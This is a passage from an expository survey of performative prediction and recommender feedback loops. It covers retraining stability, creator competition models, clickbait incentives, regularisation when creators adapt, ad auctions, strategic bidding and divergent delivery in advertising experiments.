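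*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites a real example of a jump, from schools rather than feeds. Schools often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cut-off. A study of Wisconsin public schools found that students' actual chance of graduating changes abruptly at the cut-off.

Keeping older data can make retraining more stable. If successive models overshoot in opposite directions, pooling the data from both cancels part of the error. Khorsandi and colleagues study this under the assumption that the loss curves with the model's predictions instead of its parameters, which neural networks can satisfy more easily. In that setting, retraining on the latest data alone is guaranteed to converge only if a ratio similar to εβ/γ is below 1. Averaging the latest two rounds raises the limit to about 1.15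 under slightly stronger assumptions. In their simulation, which again used real credit records and modelled responses, adding the previous round's data nearly halved the jump in loss after early deployments. Longer windows helped less and used more time and memory. Under Perdomo and colleagues' original conditions, old data can at best halve the fraction of the error that remains after each round in the hardest cases.

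Even the example that alternated between 1 and 0 converges if the platform trains on the whole log. Suppose the platform starts at 1 and fits each new model to every outcome so far. Its first eight predictions are 1, 0, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½ and 3/7, and they approach the optimum of ½. Farina and Perdomo use a version of this example to introduce a general theorem that makes no assumption about how producers respond.

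The theorem depends on a quantity called regret. Regret is the total loss of the deployed models, each measured on the records collected while it was deployed, minus the lowest total loss any single model would have had on all the same records. An algorithm has "no regret" if its average regret per round shrinks to zero even when an opponent picks the data. Farina and Perdomo prove that if a platform uses such an algorithm and then chooses at random among the models it has deployed, the resulting mixture is performatively stable to within the average regret. This means that no single model would fit the data from the whole mixture better than the mixture does by more than that amount.

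The proof relies on the platform choosing each model before it collects that model's records. Sampling errors in the records are therefore as likely to favour the deployed model as any rival, so they average out over many rounds and leave only the regret. Earlier researchers proved limits on regret for many algorithms, and those limits apply here. With gradient descent, the standard method of improving a model in small steps, the remaining instability shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T over T rounds if the loss is convex. If the loss is strongly convex, refitting to all the logged records shrinks it faster, at a rate of about log(T)/T.

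A mixture is easier to find than a single stable model, which may not exist and can be very hard to compute even when it does. Once εβ/γ is above 1, finding a stable model is PPAD-complete, meaning it belongs to a class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm. Farina and Perdomo credit this result to *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026).

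Farina and Perdomo argue that their theorem explains why common training methods don't cause runaway feedback loops. This is true only in a narrow sense, because regret compares the deployed models with an alternative model on records that the deployed models produced. If the platform had used the alternative, producers would have supplied different items. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) uses a stricter measure, Stackelberg regret, which evaluates the alternative on the responses it would have drawn. A platform can have no ordinary regret while its feed gets steadily worse. In the headline example, the click model had no ordinary regret because its predictions stayed correct while provocative headlines spread. Farina and Perdomo acknowledge that in the worst cases a stable solution has the highest performative risk possible.

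The assumptions behind these algorithms also don't match real feeds. The rates above are for convex losses, and the loss of a deep neural network is not convex in its parameters. The theorem for mixtures also assumes that people respond to the particular model drawn for them. This is possible for a student whose school makes one prediction about her, but a creator whose video is ranked by several models in a day can respond only to their combined effect.

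### Delay, memory and competition

The distribution map assumes that producers have fully responded by the next retraining. In practice, they hear about changes at different times and keep habits formed under older models. Farina and Perdomo describe how Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022) earlier modeled this delay, treating each round's data as a blend of the previous round's data and the full response to the current model.

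Gradual adaptation can make predictions swing less from one retraining to the next. In the example that alternated between 1 and 0, suppose only a tenth of the data adjusts in each round. If the platform starts from a prediction of 1 and fits each model to the latest data, its predictions fall slowly and then move between about 0.47 and 0.53. But if everyone responds fully and one round late, the predictions become 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and so on. The swings are as large as before and last twice as long. A platform therefore needs to know whether its producers adapt a few at a time or all together after a delay.

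Farina and Perdomo extend their theorem to data that depend in any way on the full history of deployed models. It then guarantees that no single model would have had a noticeably lower average loss than the sequence of models the platform actually used, measured on the records from that sequence. The theorem still holds when people learn slowly, act out of habit or respond to rumours, but the data may never stop changing.

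Many creators post the same video on several platforms, so each platform's data also depend on the others' models. Narang and colleagues (2023) found that retraining by several platforms converges if the squares of their individual εβ/γ ratios add up to less than 1. If every ratio is 0.6, the sum is 0.72 for two platforms, which meets the condition, and 1.08 for three, which doesn't, although each platform would converge on its own. Farina and Perdomo's result doesn't require this condition either, provided that every platform uses a no-regret algorithm. In that case, the mixture of the platforms' joint choices over time becomes stable.

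Producers also respond to one another because they compete for the same places near the top. The distribution map can include this competition only if the competition reaches the same outcome every time the platform deploys the same model.

### Who moves first

In the theory so far, the platform deploys a model first and producers respond. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar et al., 2021) argues that the order depends on who updates faster. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers do best to write messages that get past it. If the filter retrains every few hours and spammers change their messages once a week, the current filter hardly matters to them. They do better to choose messages based on how the filter will change in response, which makes them the leaders and the filter the follower.

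Some people already act this way. Zrnic and colleagues cite research on ride-share drivers who log off together, wait for the pricing algorithm to raise fares in response to the apparent shortage, and then log back in.

It might seem that a platform would always want to lead, but both sides can do better when the agents do. In one example, agents inflate a feature to raise their predicted outcome, and the designer uses linear regression to predict the true outcome. Suppose the honest weight on the feature is 1. If all agents inflate it by an amount a, the best-fitting weight falls to 1/(1 + a²), so each agent gains

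a/(1 + a²).

This gain is largest at a = 1, where it equals 0.5. If agents could inflate the feature by up to 2, they would stop at 1 when leading, because any more would make the designer give the feature too little weight. When the designer leads, the weight is already set, so agents inflate by the full 2. The designer anticipates this and sets a lower weight, so the agents gain only 0.4. The designer also loses more from gaming, 0.4 compared with 0.25 when the agents lead.

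The regression in this example has no constant term, but most real regressions do, and a constant term would subtract any shift that everyone makes equally. This objection doesn't apply to another example from Zrnic and colleagues, a classifier that only agents with a negative label try to fool. In that example too, both sides do at least as well when the agents lead. Their evidence consists of mathematical proofs, and simulations in which the faster side makes up to 200 updates for each update by the slower side.

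To benefit from leading, the agents also have to act as a group. A single bicycle shop has almost no effect on the next model's weights, so it gains by inflating a feature as far as it can, even if this lowers the feature's value for everyone else. Drivers who log off together can also show restraint as a group, and so can a company that runs thousands of accounts. Unorganized creators would find this much harder, even on a platform that retrains every day.

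A platform may also lead and follow at the same time, because its predictions and its objective can change at different speeds. If it retrains its prediction model daily but gives replies the same weight for a year, it follows producers in its predictions but leads them in setting the weight, which they have a year to adapt to.

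## Content creators competing for recommendation

A feed has only so many places near the top, so what a creator gains by improving a video depends on what other creators have made. The bicycle shop's repair video can fall from first place to third without any change to the model if two rivals post better ones. Theorists study this as a game in which creators compete for exposure by choosing what to make, and the recommender decides who sees it. The games below cover the response link of the feedback loop in detail but leave out logging and retraining.

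### Two creators and two audiences

Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt (2022), in *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems*, describe each user and each item by a list of numbers, called a vector. A user's numbers are her tastes, and an item's numbers are how much it offers of each thing she might want. The matching score multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results:

score = u₁p₁ + u₂p₂ + … 

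Many real recommenders compute scores this way, with vectors learned from past ratings. The platform shows each user the item with the highest score and breaks ties at random. A creator's profit is the number of users who see her item, minus the cost of making it:

profit = users won − ‖p‖ᵝ

Here ‖p‖, the length of the item's vector, represents quality, and β (at least 1) sets how steeply costs rise with quality. The vector's direction represents the item's genre.

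Suppose the shop owner and one rival compete for two viewers. One viewer wants only repair instruction, so her vector is (1, 0), and the other wants only comedy, so his is (0, 1). A video (x, y) scores x with the first viewer and y with the second. If β is 2, the video costs x² + y² to make.

Both creators start with (0.5, 0.5), which costs each of them 0.5. They tie, so each expects one viewer and a profit of 0.5. If one creator moves to (0.51, 0.51), that creator wins both viewers and earns about 1.48. The other then has a reason to go slightly higher, and so on up to (1, 1), where two viewers only just cover the cost. The loser then does better to make nothing. Once the loser stops, the winner can cut quality almost to zero, which gives the loser a reason to come back.

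In an equilibrium, no creator gains by changing their videos while the others keep theirs. This game has no pure equilibrium, which is one where each creator settles on a single video. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that the same is true for any set of users and any β of at least 1.

The game has a mixed equilibrium, in which creators choose their videos at random. Suppose the rival makes (t, t), with t drawn so that it falls below any level x between 0 and 1 with probability x². A video (x, y) then wins the first viewer with probability x² and the second with probability y². Its expected audience is x² + y² viewers, which equals its cost. Every video with x and y up to 1 therefore makes zero profit on average, so a creator can't do better than to draw his own video in the same way. The randomness can represent differences between creators, or one creator's many uploads. A mixed equilibrium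 also gives the same distribution of items each time, as the distribution map requires, whereas creators who keep outdoing one another do not.

### When fair rankings are unstable

Creators may also keep changing topics in response to one another when they choose only a topic and producing quality takes no effort. Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz (2018) prove this in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Recommendation Systems with Strategic Content Providers*, using an example with two creators, three viewers and three possible items. The table below follows their pattern, with topics and numbers added for illustration. Each entry is a viewer's satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 1.

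| Topic | Viewer 1 | Viewer 2 | Viewer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Racing | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Touring | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |

If the platform shows each viewer whatever satisfies her most, racing wins two of the three viewers against repair, touring wins two against racing, and repair wins two against touring. As in rock, paper, scissors, at least one creator can always gain by switching topics.

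Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz prove that no recommender can always show something and guarantee a pure equilibrium while meeting four fairness conditions. The conditions are that the recommender never shows a viewer an item that gives her no satisfaction, gives equally satisfying items an equal chance of being shown, gives the most satisfying item the best chance, and treats each viewer independently of who else is on the platform.

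They solve this by sometimes showing nothing. They set each item's chance of display using the Shapley value, a standard rule for dividing a joint gain according to what each participant adds. If two creators' items give a viewer satisfaction a and b, where a is larger, the viewer sees the better item with probability a − b/2, the other with probability b/2, and neither with probability 1 − a. In the table, each creator expects 1.15 displays if the two choose different topics and 0.7 if they choose the same one, so any pair of different topics is an equilibrium.

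The drawback is that viewer 1, who is offered only repair and racing, sees nothing half the time. Showing nothing makes sense for an app that inserts advertisements, because the app can still show its map or news, but a feed made up entirely of creators' posts has nothing else to show.

Even a stable outcome can serve users badly, because exposure depends on which item ranks first, not on how large its lead is. In another of Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz's examples, a creator can offer an item that gives three users satisfaction of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, or one that gives them 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2. Her rival's item gives them 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. She picks the second item because it wins two users, while the first wins only one. Total satisfaction is then 2.0, but it would have been 2.6 with the first item.

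### Specialists and generalists

Competition might push creators towards niches or towards one broadly appealing style. In Jagadeesan and colleagues' model, this depends on the cost of serving two tastes at once. A video that scores t with both the repair viewer and the comedy viewer can win twice as many viewers as one that scores t with only one of them, but it costs 1.4 times as much to make if β is 1, twice as much if β is 2, and four times as much if β is 4. When β is above 2, appealing to both viewers more than doubles the cost but at most doubles the audience, so creators specialise.

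The threshold is higher when tastes are more alike. For two equal groups of users whose vectors are an angle θ apart, it is

β* = 2/(1 − cos θ),

which gives 2 for unrelated tastes and 4 for tastes 60 degrees apart. It doesn't depend on how many creators there are. Creators who specialise also don't simply divide into a repair camp and a comedy camp. With two equal groups of users and any finite number of creators, every equilibrium has either one genre or infinitely many, because creators spread out over different mixtures. Specialising can make them better off: profit is always zero when everyone makes the same genre, and can be positive when they don't, since each faces less competition.

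These results assume that the platform knows every user's tastes exactly and that all creators have the same costs. Jagadeesan and colleagues expect that differences in cost would increase specialisation.

Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, drop production costs and look at the recommender instead. In their "exposure game" all items have length 1, so creators choose only a genre. The recommender doesn't always show the top item. It shows item i with a probability proportional to

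exp(scoreᵢ/τ),

where τ, the temperature, controls how evenly it spreads exposure. At τ = 0 only the best match appears, and at a very high τ every item has the same chance. Platforms raise τ when they explore, which means showing some items they are less sure about in order to collect labels for them.

Suppose four creators serve the repair viewer and the comedy viewer, and all four make an equal mix of repair and comedy, (0.71, 0.71). Each gets a quarter of the exposure to each viewer, or 0.5 in total. If one creator switches to pure repair and τ is 0.1, her exposure rises to 0.86, nearly all of it from the repair viewer. If τ is 1, her exposure falls to 0.45, because the recommender shows the repair viewer so many other videos that matching that viewer's taste perfectly adds little exposure, less than the creator loses with the comedy viewer.

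More exploration can therefore lead to less variety. Hron and colleagues prove that when exploration (τ) is high enough, no creator can gain more than a tiny amount by moving away from the average taste of all users. Exploration gives niche items in a fixed catalogue more exposure, so a platform might reasonably use it to correct the skew in its log, but it also gives creators less reason to make niche items.

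With two creators, two-number vectors and τ = 0, a pure equilibrium always exists if the vectors contain no negative numbers, but may not exist if they do. An engineer might decide whether to allow negative numbers for reasons unrelated to creators.

Hron and colleagues also simulated 10 or 100 creators adapting to recommenders fitted to film ratings from 943 MovieLens users and listening records from 13,698 LastFM users. At τ = 1, the creators converged on the same content on both datasets. On MovieLens, where 71% of the users are men, recommenders with longer vectors gave creators more reason to target men. Longer vectors describe tastes in more detail, which allows finer targeting.

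The simulated creators know the whole system and can place an item's vector wherever they like. Hron and colleagues consider this control their model's least realistic assumption. A real creator can change a video's length or caption, but she usually doesn't know how the change will move the video's vector.

### Quality and clickbait together

In the models described so far, a higher score always means a better match for the user. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who can raise engagement both through quality, which users like, and through tricks, which they dislike. On Twitter, for example, a better post draws more plain retweets, while an offensive one draws more retweets with angry comments. A formula that counts all retweets equally rewards both kinds of post.

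It might seem that creators would choose one or the other. The model predicts that they use both, and that the better posts contain more tricks. A simple version shows why. Suppose that a viewer's benefit from a video is

1 + quality − clickbait,

and that she watches only if this is at least zero. Engagement is quality plus clickbait, and clickbait costs next to nothing. A creator with a video of quality 3 can add 4 units of clickbait before the viewer leaves, for an engagement of 7. With quality 5 he can add 6 units and reach 11. Quality buys the viewer's tolerance, and the creator uses it up.

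In this example the viewer's benefit is zero whichever video wins. If the platform instead picked at random among videos that viewers would accept, creators would have no reason to put effort into quality or clickbait, and the viewer would get a plain video with a benefit of 1. Immorlica and colleagues prove that ranking by engagement can leave users worse off than random recommendations. Ranking by engagement can even produce less engagement than ranking by quality would, although they acknowledge that a platform often can't observe quality.

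They also find that raising the cost of clickbait can lower the quality of what people see. Suppose each unit of quality costs 0.1 and a place at the top is worth 1. If clickbait is free, creators will produce quality up to 10. If it costs 0.05 a unit, they still use as much as viewers will tolerate, because it raises engagement at a lower cost than quality does. That leaves them less to spend on quality, and they stop at about 6.3. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that a platform might therefore raise quality by publishing its metric, since this lowers the cost of gaming it.

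That advice depends heavily on viewers knowing what they will get before they watch, and clickbait often works because they don't. If viewers discover the trick only after clicking, a creator doesn't need quality to make them tolerate it, so the link between clickbait and quality weakens. Immorlica and colleagues acknowledge that real users can't always judge an item in advance.

### How to divide exposure among creators

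A platform can also choose how much exposure each rank receives. *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity* (Golrezaei, Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2026) models this as a contest with prizes. Each of n creators picks a quality q at a cost of qᵝ, and the platform recommends the item in k-th place with probability pₖ. The platform may care about the quality of what users see, the average quality of all submissions, or a weighted mix of the two.

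For any such mixture, they prove that the best policy has the form

p₁ ≥ p₂ = … = pₙ₋₁ ≥ pₙ = 0.

The top-ranked creator may get extra exposure, those in the middle get equal exposure, and the last gets none. If the platform cares only about the quality of what users see, it should show only the best item. If it cares only about average quality across creators and costs rise ever more steeply (β above 1), it should give equal exposure to all creators except the last.

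With three creators and β = 2, their formulas give the following results.

| Policy | Average quality submitted | Average quality shown |
|---|---|---|
| Show only the best item | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Show the top two equally often | 0.56 | 0.62 |

A single large prize pushes a few creators to quality levels that take great effort to reach, while many others give up early. Smaller prizes keep more creators working at levels where quality still takes little effort. Under both policies, the last-place creator gets no exposure, so the log would contain no labels for her item.

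In this contest, quality has only one dimension, and the platform ranks it correctly. Creators can't use clickbait or serve a niche. A platform that ranked by engagement would award the same prizes for the combination of quality and tricks such as clickbait.

### Estimating tastes when creators will move

The models above mostly assume that the platform knows what users like. Wang, Xu and Li (2025), in *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare*, ask how it should estimate tastes from noisy ratings if creators will then adapt to the estimates. Each rating is the true matching score plus random noise. The platform picks the taste vector u that minimises

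(sum of squared errors in predicting the ratings) + λ‖u‖².

The second term, called regularisation, pulls the estimate towards zero, which makes it less sensitive to noise (lower variance) but systematically wrong (higher bias). The platform chooses λ to maximise the total value users get from their recommendations.

Wang and colleagues begin with a single user and two unrelated types of content, a common "trend" type and a rarer "niche" type. If the user has rated N items of one type, then, leaving noise aside, the platform's estimate is

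estimated taste = true taste × N/(N + λ).

Suppose a viewer has rated nine trend videos and one niche video, and her true tastes are 0.8 for trend and 0.6 for niche. With a regularisation strength of λ = 1, the estimates are 0.72 and 0.30. The niche estimate shrinks much more because it is based on only one rating.

This does no harm when the catalogue is fixed, because the platform only has to decide which type to show, and trend is the right choice. A larger λ even helps by stopping one unusually high niche rating from reversing the order.

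If creators adapt, they make whatever mixture the platform estimates she wants, and in equilibrium she receives a video that matches that estimate exactly. An error in the estimate that didn't affect the order of two existing videos therefore determines what creators make. Without regularisation or noise, the estimate is right and the video is worth 1 to her. With λ = 1, the video contains too much trend content and is worth 0.97, and with λ = 10 it is worth 0.88.

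Wang and colleagues prove that for a user who prefers the trend type, the best regularisation strength λ is smaller when creators adapt, if there are many items and enough noise to make mistakes likely. The difference largely disappears for a user who prefers the niche type, because regularisation should then be weak whether or not creators adapt. For example, if her true tastes are 0.6 for trend and 0.8 for niche, λ = 1 gives estimates of 0.54 and 0.40, so the platform picks the wrong type even from a fixed catalogue.

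They tested this in simulations with ten creators. In each round, a creator tried a small random change and kept it if her reward didn't fall. The synthetic markets had 400 users, who all preferred the trend type in one market and the niche type in the other. Two further tests used real ratings, 100,000 from MovieLens and 37,126 from the Instant Video category of Amazon's product reviews. They extracted taste vectors from these ratings, treated them as the truth, and added noise. The ranges below cover four schemes for rewarding creators.

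| Test | Best λ, fixed items | Best λ, adapting creators |
|---|---|---|
| Trend market | 10 or more | 0 to 1 |
| Niche market | close to 0 | close to 0 |
| MovieLens, one recommendation | 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| MovieLens, five recommendations | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Amazon, one recommendation | 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| Amazon, five recommendations | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.3 |

Wang and colleagues also varied the number of creators, the dataset and the method used to extract vectors. The best λ was lower when creators adapted in 30 of these 32 comparisons and equal in the other two. The direction of the result looks robust within the simulation, but the exact values are less certain. Each curve averages ten draws of the noise, and the error bars on the MovieLens and Amazon results show only 0.2 standard deviations, less than one standard error for ten independent draws.

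The paper describes a feedback loop, but its simulations stop after the creators respond and don't include retraining. The platform estimates users' tastes once, from ratings of the original items, and keeps those estimates while creators change their content.

Their formula suggests what retraining would do in the single-user case. Suppose all the creators have moved to the estimated mixture of trend and niche, and the platform re-estimates the user's tastes only from her ratings of these new videos. Because every video has the same proportions, the ratings show how much she likes that mixture but not whether she would prefer another. With any λ above zero, the new estimate points in the same direction as the old one, so creators have no reason to move. The model would be performatively stable but could still be wrong about her, and the new ratings would not reveal the error. Keeping the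 old ratings would help, as would having a few creators who hadn't adapted. With many users of different tastes, creators would spread out, and the outcome is harder to predict.

### Evidence from real creators

Evidence about real creators is much thinner than the theory. Jagadeesan and colleagues cite reports that musicians changed the length and structure of their songs in response to Spotify's algorithm and its payment rules. These reports suggest that creators respond, but they don't separate the effect of ranking from the effect of pay. Hron and colleagues cite press coverage of Facebook's 2018 ranking change, after which BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, warned that the update was boosting junk and divisive content. He was in a good position to notice, but his business also depended on Facebook's traffic. Neither example has a comparison group or a measured effect.

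Platforms find these effects hard to measure too. A company can test a new ranking on a random half of its users and compare them with the rest. Hron and colleagues explain that it can't easily split creators this way, because a creator assigned to one version would lose part of her audience. Creators also take time to adapt, so a short trial may end before they respond.

In Jagadeesan and colleagues' simplest model, which has one type of user, creators make better items when they have fewer rivals, because each has a better chance of winning. But in Qian and Xie's Twitch study, smaller creators put in less effort after a star left, perhaps because viewing fell too. The model assumes a fixed audience, but a departing star may take viewers with her, leaving fewer for the remaining creators.

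Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues (2026) note in *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* that the main models of creator adaptation treat users as static. In their own model, recommended content shifts users' opinions, and creators drift towards the opinions of the users they reach. If the recommender always gives users the closest match, creators form clusters. But these creators follow their audiences automatically and don't compete for exposure, so the model can't show how changing tastes would alter the results above.

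Among the competition models, only the one by Immorlica and colleagues comes with a test on real people's posts. They report that quality and gaming are positively correlated in a Twitter dataset, as their model predicts. This is useful evidence against the idea that creators choose either quality or tricks, but weaker evidence for the model's mechanism, because skilled writers might be better at both for reasons unrelated to the ranking. A stronger test would follow the same accounts through a change in the ranking formula. The MovieLens, LastFM and Amazon tests use real people's tastes but simulate every creator, so the effects of exploration on variety and of regularisation on user welfare remain untested on real creators.

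## Advertisers, auctions and click prediction

Unlike creators, who have to win a place near the top with what they post, advertisers can also pay for one. They can get more exposure by offering more money or by changing the ad so that the platform expects more people to respond to it.

### How an auction ranks advertisements

Each time someone searches or opens a feed, the platform holds an auction among the ads that could appear. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, describe the auction behind Microsoft's Bing search engine. Each advertiser enters a bid, the most it will pay for a click. A model predicts how likely the user is to click on each ad, and the ad's score is

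score = bid × predicted click rate.

The ads with the highest scores get the best positions, provided they exceed a minimum called the reserve. Each winner pays the smallest bid that would have kept its position. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar auction at Meta, which combines the bid with the predicted chance of the outcome the advertiser wants, such as a click or a purchase, and with an estimate of the ad's quality.

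As in a feed, the log covers only what the platform showed, in this case ads that won earlier auctions. If the model overestimates an ad's click rate, the ad wins and the new records correct the mistake, but an ad it underestimates may keep losing. An advertiser can partly get around this by bidding high for a while, which puts even a poor ad into the training data.

### A teasing headline

Suppose ad A bids 2.00 and has a predicted click rate of 2%, for a score of 0.040. It loses to ad B, which bids 1.00 and has a predicted click rate of 5%, for a score of 0.050. A's owner then adopts a teasing headline. The platform sees A's click rate rise to 3% in other auctions, where A wins against weaker rivals. A's score is now 0.060, so it beats B.

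Many of the extra clicks come from people who are merely curious. Purchases per click fall from 5% to 3%, and purchases per showing fall from 0.10% to 0.09%.

| Per 100,000 showings of ad A | Plain headline | Teasing headline |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Purchases | 100 | 90 |

A model trained on clicks learns that the teasing headline raises the response by half. That estimate is correct, as with provocative headlines in a feed, so there is no error for retraining to fix, and other advertisers have a reason to copy A.

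A model trained on purchases would learn that the headline lowers purchases by a tenth, but it would need far more data. The difference in purchases reaches two standard errors only after about 760,000 showings of each headline, compared with about 2,000 for the difference in clicks.

The pricing rule should discourage A's owner, too. To beat B, the owner now pays 0.050/0.03 = 1.67 per click, or 50 per 1,000 showings. With the plain headline, the owner could have beaten B by bidding just over 2.50 per click, which also comes to 50 per 1,000 showings. The teasing headline makes each click cheaper but brings fewer purchases for the same money.

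If a purchase is worth 40 to A's owner, a click is worth 2.00 with the plain headline and 1.20 with the teasing one. An owner who tracks sales would cut the bid to 1.20 or less, which would reduce A's score to at most 0.036, and A would lose again. This correction fails if the owner looks only at clicks or makes money by deceiving the people who click.

Platforms can also give predicted clicks less weight. Bottou and colleagues tested a formula, proposed by earlier researchers, that raises the predicted click rate to a power below 1. With a power of 0.5, A's new headline would raise its score by 22% instead of 50%. The formula was meant to allow for uncertain predictions, and the weaker reward for teasing headlines is a side effect. The drawback is that bids count for more, so A would have beaten B even with the plain headline.

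### Three feedback loops at Bing

Bottou and colleagues describe three delayed effects of Bing's choice of ads. Users who see irrelevant ads learn to ignore ads or to search elsewhere. Advertisers change their bids in response to the return they got. The ads that Bing shows also determine the data for training later models. Each page adds a tiny amount to the effects on users and advertisers, which build up over weeks.

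The researchers tested changes to the reserve for the ad positions above the search results. For five weeks, they multiplied this reserve by a random number on each page view and collected records of 22 million pages. They could then estimate the effect of a proposed setting by giving more weight to the pages whose random reserve was close to it. They checked the method on a separate group of pages with reserves about 18% lower, and the estimates closely matched the measured results.

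These estimates explicitly assume that neither users nor advertisers react. Randomising pages can't remove this assumption, because an advertiser's bid applies to treated and untreated pages alike. If Bing raises the reserve on half of its pages, A's owner picks a bid that suits the combined results, so neither half shows what the owner would bid if the change applied everywhere. Dividing the advertisers into two groups doesn't help either, since advertisers from both groups compete in the same auctions. Bottou and colleagues think it is probably impossible to control for users and advertisers at the same time.

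They propose to calculate the advertisers' response instead. They assume that each advertiser picks the bid that maximises

profit = V × clicks − payments,

where V is the value of a click to that advertiser. At the best bid, a slight increase adds as much to payments as to the value of clicks, so

V = extra payments / extra clicks.

For example, if a slightly higher bid would bring 10 more clicks a day and raise daily payments by 25, a click must be worth about 2.50.

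To estimate these quantities, the platform has to see what slightly different bids would achieve. It can't change the bids themselves, because advertisers expect to pay prices based on what they entered. But the score is a product, so randomly changing the predicted click rate has the same effect on the ranking. Once the platform has estimated each V, it can work out how every advertiser would adjust its bid after a small change in the scoring, taking account of everyone else's adjustments. The total effect is then

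direct effect + sum over advertisers of (change in bid × effect of that bid).

Suppose a higher reserve price directly raises revenue by 0.5%, but advertisers respond with lower bids that reduce revenue by 0.3%. The total gain is 0.2%, but an ordinary test would measure something closer to 0.5%.

The calculation works only for small changes, and only for advertisers whose ads appear often enough to provide data. It leaves out businesses that might start to advertise. It also assumes that advertisers change only their bids, so it would miss A's new headline. Bottou and colleagues say the programme is not yet fully realised, and they report no measured advertiser response to compare with the calculation.

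### Strategic bidding in real auctions

Advertisers respond to one another. In *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions*, Edelman and Ostrovsky (2007) studied bids from June 2002 to June 2003 in 1,000 of the busiest keyword markets at Overture, a search advertising company. Overture ranked ads by bid alone and generally charged advertisers their bids.

Suppose a click is worth 0.60 to one advertiser and 0.80 to another. The first bids 0.60 and the second bids 0.61. The first can't profitably win, so it drops to the minimum bid of 0.05 and keeps second place for much less. The second then needs only 0.06 to stay on top. They outbid each other a cent at a time until they are back at 0.60 and 0.61, and the cycle starts again. On a graph, the bids form a sawtooth pattern. Edelman and Ostrovsky found this pattern for most keywords and most of the year, often with software placing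 the bids.

They also estimated what Overture would have earned from an auction designed so that advertisers do best by bidding honestly. Revenue would have been about 7% to 9% higher for keywords with at least ten bidders, but the average estimate across all keywords was 34% lower. They consider these figures lower bounds because they used each advertiser's highest bid of the week as the value of a click, and the true value may be higher. The evidence that advertisers bid strategically is therefore much stronger than the evidence of what it cost Overture.

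In 2005, Edelman and Ostrovsky checked the top ad for ten search phrases on Google and Yahoo! about every seven minutes for 12 days. On both sites, the top ad typically changed after 14 minutes. On Google, one advertiser for "arthritis" repeatedly regained first place within minutes of losing it, probably by using software. Edelman and Ostrovsky could see only the rankings, not the bids, and they acknowledge possible technical causes. Google also used click rates to rank ads, so a revised click prediction could have changed the order.

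*Empirical Price Modeling for Sponsored Search* (Gabbard, Kulesza and colleagues, 2007) found more "jamming" in real auctions than there would be if advertisers chose their bids independently, which is another sign of strategy. Jamming usually means bidding just below a rival to raise the price the rival pays.

All of this is good evidence for the response link of the feedback loop. But Overture's ranking used no click prediction, so its advertisers were adapting to a fixed rule and to one another, not to a model that retrains.

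### When the advertiser supplies the label

Overture's bidding software needed only a maximum price per click. With newer forms of automated bidding, an advertiser can set a goal, such as an average cost per purchase, and let the platform choose each bid. A simple version uses the rule

bid per click = target cost per purchase × predicted purchases per click.

If A's owner sets a target of 40 per purchase, the software bids 2.00 with the plain headline. Once the data show that only 3% of clicks on the teasing headline lead to a purchase, the software bids 1.20 and A loses to B. Automated bidding can therefore lower a bid that a careless owner would leave too high, as long as the purchase data are accurate.

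The platform can count clicks itself, but purchases usually happen on the advertiser's own site, so it often depends on the advertiser to report them. The advertiser also chooses which outcome to record. In *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, Braun and Schwartz (2024) describe a 2018 Facebook campaign to recruit staff for the City of Detroit. The city wanted qualified employees, but the outcome recorded as the label was a completed interest form on a web page that the researchers had built with the city.

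Advertisers, who have an interest in the ranking, therefore supply some of the labels used to produce it. Suppose A's owner starts to count newsletter sign-ups as purchases, which brings the reported rate back to 5%. The software bids 2.00 again and A wins, but the owner now pays about 56 for each real purchase instead of 40. Inflating the reports is expensive for an owner who pays for the ads, but it may benefit an agency whose fee depends on reported sales.

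If the platform charges per purchase, advertisers have the opposite incentive, which is to underreport sales. An advertiser that hides half its sales halves its bill until the model learns the lower purchase rate and gives the ad a lower score. The advertiser would then have to double its bid per purchase to keep its place, which cancels the saving. The faster the platform retrains the model, the sooner the saving ends.

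False sales reports, like arranged likes, can distort the model's predictions for similar shops that report honestly. These examples follow from the incentives but don't show how often advertisers misreport sales.

### Misleading results from advertisers' own tests

Advertisers learn what works partly from A/B tests, in which a platform randomly assigns users to one of two ads. The platform's delivery algorithm then selects which of those users see their assigned ad. If it selects different kinds of people for each ad, the test compares audiences as well as ads. Researchers call this divergent delivery.

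When an algorithm shows two ads to different audiences, it can reverse the result of a test between them. Suppose a bicycle shop tests a racing ad and a family ad. Keen cyclists click on the racing ad 4% of the time and the family ad 5% of the time. For casual cyclists the rates are 1% and 1.2%, so the family ad does better with both groups. But the algorithm shows the racing ad to an audience that is 80% keen cyclists, and the family ad to one that is only 30% keen cyclists. The racing ad gets a click rate of 3.4% and the family ad gets 2.3%. The shop concludes that racing ads work better and makes more of them, which then enter the training data.

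In the Detroit campaign, Braun and Schwartz tested 14 ads on 96,150 people. Women made up 52.2% of those who saw ads for domestic violence officers and 47.4% of those who saw ads for patrol officers. The gap was larger between two public service announcements, where women made up 57.0% of the audience for one about school attendance and 50.8% for one about a police athletics programme. The researchers could see gender in the results but not the many other traits that the algorithm may have used, so they couldn't correct for those traits.

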